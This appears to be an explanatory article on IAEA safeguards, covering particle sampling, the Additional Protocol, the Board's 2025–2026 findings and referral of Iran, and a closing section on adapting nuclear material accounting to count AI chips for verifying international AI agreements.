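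Complementary access is a small part of inspection work. The IAEA used it 183 times in 2018, in about 6% of its field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

In Iraq, the protocol would have let inspectors enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha, but they would have needed a reason to suspect Tarmiya before they could gain access to it.

South Korea's case shows that the wider declarations can bring undeclared material to light without a confrontation. Its protocol took effect in February 2004. While preparing its first declaration, the government learned that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and never reported it, and it told the IAEA in August 2004. The scientists had made only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, at an average enrichment of 10% and a maximum of 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did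 not refer the case to the Security Council.

### What one particle can reveal

Plants that process uranium release fine dust, even when they are clean enough to work in safely. Some of it settles on floors, pipes and door frames and stays for years. An inspector wipes a surface with a square of clean cotton and seals it in two bags. The IAEA sends the cloth under a code number to laboratories in several countries, so the analysts do not know where it came from.

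A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle of uranium oxide. A particle one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about five trillionths of a gram of uranium, or some 13 billion atoms. In natural uranium, about 93 million of those would be uranium-235. If a mass spectrometer registered only one atom in a thousand, it would count about 93,000 atoms of uranium-235, with a random error of roughly the square root of that count, about 300 atoms or 0.3%.

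Measuring particles one by one matters because an average can hide a highly enriched particle. If a cloth held 999 particles enriched to 4% and one of the same size enriched to 60%, the average would be 4.06%. Analysts might overlook that increase, but they could not mistake the 60% particle for 4% uranium if they measured it separately.

If the plant's operator has declared that it never enriches above 5%, a particle enriched to 60% contradicts the declaration, because no ordinary process at the plant could have produced it. A significant amount of uranium-236 shows that the uranium has been in a reactor, because uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron. Plutonium dust can reveal reprocessing, as it did at Yongbyon.

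There may still be an innocent explanation. A used centrifuge can carry particles from another country, enrichment can briefly rise above the intended level when a cascade starts up, and an inspector can carry dust from one plant to another. The IAEA therefore prepares its sampling kits in a clean laboratory, keeps blank cloths for comparison and usually asks more than one laboratory to analyse an important sample. Inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much material was present, so they use it to decide what to ask and where to look next.

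Getting the answers can take years. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. When inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, although Syria had declared no nuclear material there. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, but Syria did not let inspectors return.

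Inspectors found the particles in one visit but could not settle what they meant until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In September 2026, Grossi told the General Conference that the IAEA had resolved the outstanding questions from Assad's time, and he credited Syria's transparency and cooperation, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* ("IAEA warning on Iran"). In June 2025, the IAEA also reported finding particles of processed uranium at three undeclared places in Iran.

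### Who has accepted the protocol

On 30 June 2025, the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states, whose protocols are narrower and do not open their weapons programmes to inspection.

States without a protocol in force at that date included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Iran signed one in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, and some governments object to taking on more duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. Egypt also objects that Israel remains outside the treaty. Brazil is also cautious because it wants to protect its centrifuge technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine.

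Saudi Arabia may acquire a nuclear industry without accepting the protocol. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that a proposed agreement with the United States does not require the protocol and does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing. Grossi nevertheless called its inspection provisions "very satisfactory". As of November 2026, American lawmakers still had to approve the agreement.

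Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Such short notice makes it harder to hide something at a known plant, but it would not have helped at a site like Tarmiya, which Iraq had never declared.

### A judgement on the whole state

The IAEA evaluates every state with a safeguards agreement each year. Analysts combine the state's own declarations, inspection results and information from other sources. In 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds, according to Xinhua. Some governments and companies also tell the agency about suspicious attempts to buy equipment, and governments may pass on intelligence. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*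 (2020) calls this evaluation of all relevant information essential.

The analysts look for contradictions between these sources. Suppose a state reports that it mines 200 tonnes of uranium a year, exports 150 and stores 10, and its declared plants use none. That leaves 40 tonnes unexplained, even though every can and fuel assembly on its lists is in place. Satellite images might show a new road from the mine to a building with heavy ventilation, and a foreign supplier might report that someone there had tried to buy corrosion-resistant valves. Each clue could have an ordinary explanation, but together they would justify questions and perhaps a visit.

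A reactor gives off heat and usually needs a visible cooling system, and a reprocessing plant needs thick shielding and releases radioactive gases. But a small centrifuge plant uses modest amounts of power and can fit into an ordinary industrial building, so satellite images alone are a poor way to find one. Trade data may be more useful, because a state would struggle to make every specialised part itself.

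For a state with an Additional Protocol, the evaluation can lead the IAEA to its "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The agency draws this conclusion only if it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It repeats the judgement every year.

El Balad reports that 75 of the 138 states with both kinds of agreement received this conclusion for 2025. The agency had not finished assessing whether the other 63 had undeclared material or activities. Another 32 states had comprehensive agreements but no protocol in force.

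The United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year running. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* describes it as the highest level of assurance the IAEA gives. But finding no sign of a hidden plant doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose one state in 100 had a hidden plant, and the evaluation had a 50% chance of finding a sign of it. Among the states where the IAEA found nothing, about one in 200 would still have a hidden plant.

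Nobody can calculate the real chance of detecting undeclared material, because there is no list of hidden buildings to sample. Inspectors can calculate it for a store of cans because they know how many cans the store should contain. The IAEA can reduce routine inspections after it draws a broader conclusion, so a wrong conclusion would also weaken the checks on declared plants.

### The dispute over state-level approaches

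The IAEA plans its inspections in each state based on its evaluation of that state, and calls the plan a state-level approach. Under its older criteria, the number of visits depended largely on the type of plant and the amount of material. Countries with big civilian industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, therefore took up a large share of the inspection work, while Iraq had two visits a year.

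Supporters argue that inspectors should spend more time on the quickest routes to a weapon and less on repeat checks that add little. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant could not quickly use the plutonium in its spent fuel, so signs of a hidden reprocessing plant may matter more there than another count of the fuel assemblies. A government can also predict and plan around fixed criteria more easily.

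From 2012 onwards, Russia argued at IAEA meetings that the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, was changing the safeguards system without the Board's approval. Under fixed criteria, two countries with the same plants could expect the same inspections. If officials could instead weigh each country's circumstances, they might treat political allies and opponents differently. Russia also objected to the use of intelligence from other states, which might be selective or false and which the accused state might never see. Other countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Iran, also questioned the change.

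The IAEA replied in two reports to the Board, in 2013 and 2014. It said that state-level approaches gave inspectors no new rights and imposed no new duties on states, since every measure still had to rest on an agreement in force. It also limited the circumstances that officials could consider to six factors:

- the state's safeguards agreements and the latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear plants and technical capabilities
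- the technical capabilities of its national accounting authority
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the nature and extent of the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's experience of carrying out safeguards there

On intelligence, the agency said that its Statute invites members to provide useful information, and that it checks this information against other sources before relying on it. It also promised to consult states about the measures it planned to use. The General Conference welcomed these assurances in September 2014, and the agency later developed state-level approaches for most states.

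The list of factors partly answers Russia's objection. Outsiders can check which plants a state has and whether its protocol is in force, but they can less easily check how the IAEA judges a state's cooperation, because the plans for individual countries are confidential. But the older criteria were biased too, since they directed inspectors towards whatever a state had chosen to declare.

The IAEA had already shown why intelligence needs checking. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the agency documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Analysts compared the names, dates and letterheads with public records and genuine correspondence. One letter from 2000 carried the signature of a minister who had been out of office for years. On 7 March 2003, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The forgery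 was careless enough to expose with public records, but a government accused using a secret source or an altered image could find it much harder to show the evidence was false.

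## From an unanswered question to the Security Council: Iran

IAEA analysts exposed the Niger letters on their own from public records, but most of the agency's questions need an answer from the state concerned, and usually a visit to check it. If the state does not cooperate, the IAEA can take the matter to its Board of Governors, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The Board did this with Iran in 2006 and again in September 2026.

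### The procedure

An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the plant or the national authority to explain it. The state must send the IAEA a special report without delay if it has reason to think material has been lost, or if an accident or attack has opened the place where the material was held.

If the state gives no convincing answer, the Director General can report to the 35-member Board. Iran's safeguards agreement, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the INFCIRC/153 template. Under Article 18, the Board can call on Iran to take any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even during a dispute over what the agreement means. Under Article 19, it can find that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" and report this to the Security Council. Iran can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, but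 not a finding under Article 19.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to remedy it, and informs all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take its three steps together or one at a time.

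A finding of non-compliance is harder to justify than a finding that the IAEA cannot verify. John Carlson (2022), a safeguards specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that non-compliance means a serious breach of the agreement, such as diverting material or refusing to cooperate. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance. A finding that the IAEA cannot verify doesn't require evidence that the state did anything wrong, and the Board can choose whether to report it. The IAEA has said that the provision on inability to verify covers cases where "technical or other circumstances" prevent verification. Carlson cites an American history of the negotiations, which records that governments wanted the Board to be able to act without a definitive finding of non-compliance.

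Before the Board reports an inability to verify, it must consider how much assurance earlier safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. Carlson also thinks the Board cannot infer diversion merely from not knowing where material went, and that the evidence would have to make diversion more likely than not. But he notes that the IAEA has never settled on a definition of either "diversion" or "non-compliance". When he wrote, the agency had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

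The IAEA cannot force its way into a building, make a government answer a letter, or impose economic sanctions. Its Statute allows it to stop technical aid, ask for the return of equipment it helped supply, and suspend a state's membership rights. These penalties are a small threat to a country that built its enrichment plants without the agency's help. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

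### Iran's first referral

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since May 1974. In 2002 the IAEA began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work there, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

The following year, Iran acknowledged that in 1991 it had imported 1,800 kg of natural uranium compounds and never reported them. The IAEA said the supplier had confirmed the transfers only recently, after repeated enquiries. Neither the supplier nor Iran had reported the transfers, so the agency's transit matching had no records to compare. The shipment contained at most 13 kg of uranium-235, less than a fifth of a significant quantity, but it gave Iran material for experiments outside the accounts. Iran had also carried out plutonium separation experiments in the 1990s at a laboratory in Tehran.

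In February 2003 Iran agreed to provide design information for new plants as soon as it decided to build them. That December it signed an Additional Protocol, which it applied until February 2006 but did not ratify. On 4 February 2006, the Board asked the Director General to send the Security Council all the agency's reports and resolutions on Iran (ElBaradei 2006).

The Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran did not, the Council adopted a series of sanctions resolutions. A 2015 deal between Iran and six other governments suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and closer monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

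### What the IAEA lost in February 2021

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped providing early design information. That month it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges.

Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants and measure the uranium there, so uranium accounting continued. But the IAEA could no longer track centrifuges from the workshop to the plant, and it cannot say how many Iran has now. If Iran made more centrifuges than it installed at declared plants, the uranium accounts would not show where the others went.

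Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether Iran could lawfully withdraw from the rule on early design information. The IAEA argues that Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and can change it only by mutual agreement. It describes Iran as the only state that has a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities but does not follow the rule.

### Two days in June 2025

On 31 May 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi sent the Board an assessment of the undeclared sites where inspectors had found traces of uranium. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance, and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board had made the same two findings when it reported North Korea to the Security Council (IAEA 1993).

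The Board did not refer Iran to the Council that day. Its finding of non-compliance concerned material that Iran might never have declared. Inspectors still had access to the declared stock of enriched uranium.

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities there on 22 June. The attacks affected seven facilities that had contained declared nuclear material: three enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, and four conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

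### The last account

The most recent figures for Iran's uranium are estimates for 13 June 2025 from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which Grossi sent to the Board in June 2026. The agency based them on what Iran had reported by 12 June 2025, its own earlier verification and the plants' past operating records. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures and assume that all the uranium in a row has the highest enrichment given.

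| Material | Uranium (kg) | Most uranium-235 it could contain (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 | Not given | Not given |
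| **Total** | **9,874.9** | | |

The uranium enriched up to 60% made up less than 5% of the total weight, but it contained more significant quantities than the rest of the hexafluoride put together:

**440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities**

The true figure would be lower if some of this uranium was enriched to less than 60%. The figure for the 20% material is even less certain, because uranium counts as highly enriched at exactly 20% but not just below it. Below 20%, the larger significant quantity of 75 kg applies, so the same stock would come to only about 0.5 significant quantities.

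Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Just before the attacks, the IAEA therefore had a good account of the most sensitive material Iran had declared.

The 440.9 kg figure describes Iran's stock on one day, and nobody has a newer figure. To update it, the IAEA would need to know how much uranium Iran has since enriched, diluted, converted or moved to another site, and how much the bombing destroyed. Iran has reported none of this. Quoting 440.9 kg as Iran's present stock assumes that none of these changes happened.

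*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes the highly enriched uranium as "unaccounted for". That is true in everyday language, but the accounting term, material unaccounted for (MUF), does not apply. MUF is the difference between the books and a physical inventory, and Iran has not updated its books, nor has anyone taken an inventory that the IAEA could check. The uranium could all still be where inspectors last saw it.

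Part of the stock was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. In March, Grossi said the agency suspected that a considerable amount of highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*, "IAEA worried about Iranian uranium enrichment plant in Isfahan"). In June, he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Both statements are weak evidence compared with a measurement, because a satellite image of a lorry cannot show what it carried.

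If the uranium is still in intact cylinders, inspectors could fairly quickly count and weigh the cylinders and measure the uranium's enrichment. If the bombing broke some open, the agency would have to estimate how much uranium was in the rubble, a problem like the one at Fukushima. A shortfall could mean either that the attack had scattered the material or that someone had removed it.

### A declared plant at an unknown address

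On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP). The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go the next day, but the attacks started first.

Nobody from the IAEA has ever seen the plant. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location was unknown.

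The agency offered to examine the design information somewhere else, such as the headquarters of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in Tehran. As of November, Iran had not let inspectors see that information either, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In 2021, Iran stopped following the rule on design information that it had accepted in 2003. Under that rule, Iran would have declared IFEP when it decided to build it, and inspectors could have known the plant's location and layout before the war. Instead, the IAEA has not visited the plant and cannot rule out that it contains an unknown number of centrifuges, with highly enriched uranium available to feed them.

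There is no public evidence that Iran has done this. In October 2026 Grossi said he saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). That is reassuring about known plants, but it reveals little about any plant whose location the IAEA does not know.

### The Cairo agreement and the second war

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. He asked Iran for a special report on the enriched uranium and for new design information on the bombed plants. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and at the end of July it reminded Iran that a check was already overdue.

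Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August. On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the damaged ones. Iran also agreed to report on the damaged facilities and their material. In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities at Bushehr and in Tehran, but Iran did not submit its report on the bombed facilities.

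On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi to report every quarter on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

Iran did not expel the inspectors, however. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the attacks. The other was a power station in the early stages of construction and had no nuclear material.

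The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA once more stopped its inspections. Satellite images later showed damage at the Natanz enrichment site and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors went back to Bushehr at the start of June, but Iran did not give them access to any other facility.

A settlement briefly seemed possible after Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a condensed Persian text of the IAEA's November report, the two presidents agreed that a final deal would determine what happened to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision, so that anyone who wanted to use it in a weapon would have to enrich it again. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*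 (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead.

An Iranian diplomat said the same week that Iran had no plan to open the bombed sites before a final agreement and practical steps to end sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over. On 19 July, Iran's deputy foreign minister said the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The IAEA repeatedly announced inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory but could not carry them out.

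### The referral of September 2026

On 10 June 2026, the Board repeated its finding of non-compliance and deplored Iran's failure to report on its declared material or give access to it. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral came almost 15 months after the first finding. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting such a finding.

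The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes. The IAEA's reports date the original finding to 12 June 2025, before any strikes. The date matters because the strikes may explain why Iran closed the bombed sites, but they cannot explain its failures to answer questions between 2019 and June 2025.

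The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto a resolution. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and could politicise a technical matter. The Council also has less left to threaten Iran with than it had in 2006, because its old sanctions resolutions came back into force on 28 September 2025 under a mechanism in the 2015 deal. Iran considers those resolutions void.

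On 1 October 2026, Iran sent the IAEA a note setting out its objections. Grossi replied that the recent resolutions dealt with possible undeclared material that the IAEA had identified since 2020 and that Iran had not explained. They did not concern the older questions covered by the agency's 2015 assessment. On 27 October he told the Security Council that reconsidering the Cairo agreement could help with the practical problems at the bombed sites.

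In its report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes Grossi's appeal for "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return. In its introduction to the report's text, Tabnak pointed out that an inability to verify does not prove that Iran diverted anything to weapons.

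Ordinary safeguards continued at Bushehr. Inspectors checked the physical inventory there in the autumn and prepared to verify spent fuel before its planned move to dry storage in 2027. The station runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so these checks provide no information about Iran's highly enriched uranium.

### Inspection under military threat

When the Board met in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said there was no technical barrier to access and that inspectors had long been ready to return, as Murphy reports. The IAEA also holds that Iran cannot legally make cooperation conditional on an end to perceived threats, as Grossi had told Iran in February.

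The text of Iran's agreement supports this. Article 26 keeps the agreement in force for as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither Article 26 nor the provisions on disputes let Iran suspend it by passing a law. Iran could end the obligation by leaving the treaty, as North Korea did, but it has not.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had told the agency on 3 November that Trump was still publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. The fighting also continued. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm on 17 November, the day before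 Grossi addressed the Board.

Iran also argues that inspections under threat could expose its facilities to further danger, according to El Balad. An inspector who found the highly enriched uranium would have to record where it was. Iran's agreement forbids the IAEA to pass such information to other states, with an exception for the Board. The Board has specifically asked for the uranium's location, and the United States, which bombed Iran's plants, is a member. A special report from Iran could also reveal targets, even without an inspection.

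Western governments can reply that the attackers hit plants whose locations everyone already knew, and that keeping inspectors out did not prevent a second round of attacks in 2026. But the uranium may have moved since the first round, so its current location could be new and useful information for an attacker. Iran's worry is strongest on this point, and the quarterly reports the Board requested add to it.

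The argument is much weaker elsewhere. Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA in February 2021, more than four years before the attacks of June 2025. Inspectors could study IFEP's drawings in an office in Tehran. The first attacks did not damage the Tehran reactor, and inspectors visited it afterwards, but Iran kept them out in 2026. But Iran did open 12 undamaged facilities between the two wars, which is evidence that access fell partly because of the renewed fighting, and not only because Iran wanted to hide things.

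Russia and China support Iran's demand that hostilities and threats end before full inspections resume, El Balad reports. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA also could not ask to inspect the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he has reminded the Board that General Conference resolutions treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter. Eslami wants the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

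### Accounts, access and enforcement

Accounting worked well for the uranium Iran declared. Until June 2025, inspectors could state its quantity, form and enrichment, and they had checked almost all of the most dangerous material. Accounting failed for the uranium Iran did not declare, beginning with the 1991 shipment. Better measurements would not have helped with the missing declarations or the gap since June 2025.

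The IAEA lost sight of Iran's nuclear program in stages: the centrifuges and plans for new plants in 2021, the enriched uranium in June 2025, and almost everything else except Bushehr in 2026. The United States and Israel share responsibility for the later losses, since inspectors were due at IFEP on the day the bombing started. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that showed where the uranium was.

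Enforcement depends on governments. After the 2006 referral, the major powers agreed on sanctions and later on a deal that gave inspectors more access. In 2026 they were divided, and one permanent member of the Security Council was at war with Iran, which the Council was supposed to bring back into compliance.

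## How the same methods could count AI chips

Some researchers want governments to account for AI chips much as they account for plutonium. An AI chip is a processor designed to train or run AI on a large scale, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips and lasts months.

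Some researchers worry that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or that people could lose control of it. Rival governments might agree on limits, such as safety tests before anyone releases a powerful model, but each would want evidence that the others were complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose getting this evidence through accounting for compute, or processing power. Inspectors would check that declared, permitted work explains nearly all large-scale use of AI chips. No international body does this today.

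### Why count chips

AI developers also need data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity, and inspectors could try to track these instead. Baker and colleagues compare them by how specialised each one is and how much space it takes up. A dataset or an algorithm can fit on a small storage device. Power stations are hard to hide, but electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to look into much of the economy to account for it. Thousands of AI chips take up a lot of space, and the chips have relatively few uses besides AI.

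Few companies can make AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). An accountant could therefore register each new chip as it left the factory.

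The case for counting chips depends on large training runs continuing to matter. Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found ways to make equally capable models with far less compute.

### The parallel, part by part

Most parts of a nuclear account have an obvious counterpart.

| Nuclear accounts | Chip accounts |
|---|---|
| Fuel assembly with its own number | Chip, or a server containing several chips |
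| Material balance area | Data centre |
| Receipt or shipment | Delivery, sale or move to another data centre |
| Material consumed or discarded | Failed or scrapped chip |
| Physical inventory | Stocktake |
| Initial report | First declaration of all existing chips |
| Significant quantity | Enough chips for a training run that the agreement restricts |
| Time limit for detection | Time those chips would need for the run |
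| Design information | Plans of the data centre's rooms and power supply |

A technician who moved a server to another room would not have to report it, because the data centre would still contain the same number of chips. If a company sold chips abroad, the seller and buyer would each have to report, with the seller listing the identifier of every chip it shipped and the buyer listing the identifiers of those it received.

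Matching these reports should be easier than matching reports of nuclear transfers, because a chip can keep the same serial number for life and can't be blended with other chips the way nuclear material can.

Chip rental has no close nuclear equivalent. Many AI companies rent chips from cloud providers. A chip can have a new user every hour without moving or changing owner, so a register of owners cannot show who used it or for what. Inspectors would need a separate record of use.

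The initial report may be the hardest part to get right. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Baker and colleagues also expect existing chips to be a problem, but think inspectors could trace the owners and locations of many of them. If a government left 20,000 chips out of its initial report, every later stocktake could still balance, just as North Korea's accounts could have balanced without its undeclared plutonium.

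### A stocktake without measurement error

A data centre would be an item facility, like a reactor. The accounts below are invented.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Previous stocktake | 10,000 |
| Received | +2,400 |
| Sold or moved elsewhere | −1,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | −150 |
| **Book inventory** | **11,250** |
| New stocktake | 11,247 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **3** |

In the invented uranium plant, imprecise scales alone could have caused the 1.3 kg shortfall. Chips are counted, not weighed or sampled, so measurement error cannot explain the three missing chips. Either someone made a mistake in the records or the count, or the chips were lost or deliberately removed without a report. The identifiers also show which three are missing, so the operator can look up when and where staff last recorded them.

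Three chips are far too few to train a large model, but the operator would still need to explain how they went missing, because the same gap in procedure could allow 3,000 to disappear.

Inspectors would need to check the entry for scrapped chips as much as the stocktake. If an operator could remove a chip from the books just by reporting it broken, inspectors couldn't tell a missing chip from a broken one. At the invented rate, a country with 100,000 chips would write off 1,500 a year. Inspectors would have to see some of these before a recycler shredded them. By the formula they use for cans of plutonium, checking 44 of the 1,500 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if there were 100.

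Baker and colleagues would have inspectors verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. A dead chip may not respond electronically, so it would need a number that inspectors could read from the chip itself.

### How many chips would matter

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is a weight, 8 kg. An equivalent for chips must also include time, because 1,000 chips running for ten days can do roughly as much work as 10,000 running for one day. Researchers therefore measure a training run by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that the chips perform.

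Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny and estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, a model released in 2023. The table shows how long such runs would take if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half the peak speed that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100:

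**Days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)**

| Training run | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 12 days | About 1 day |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations (GPT-4) | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 3.2 years | 116 days |

A lower threshold would require faster inspections as well as a more complete count. With a threshold of 10²⁶, a yearly stocktake could find that 1,000 chips were missing long before anyone could finish a prohibited run on them. But the same chips could reach 10²⁴ in less than two weeks, so with that threshold inspectors would need cameras or some other continuous check.

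Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of advanced chips working for several months. They suggest that governments might raise it to hundreds of thousands of chips, because the largest projects were approaching that scale in early 2025. A high threshold would exempt universities and small companies, and small errors in the accounts would matter less. But Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

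### How many chips to check

Suppose a country's register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding out if 1,000 are missing. The sampling formula gives:

**100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299 chips**

The sample has to be much larger if a smaller loss matters.

| Chips missing from the register of 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 |
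| 100 | 2,950 |
| 16 | 17,100 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

Detecting ten empty cans in the store of 1,000 plutonium cans took a similar number of tests, 259. In both cases 1% of the items were missing. But 259 tests covered more than a quarter of the cans, while 299 tests would cover only 0.3% of the chips on the register.

A real register could be much longer. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. In a register of that size, inspectors would have to check about 12,000 chips to detect that 1,000 were missing, or about 1,200 if 10,000 were missing.

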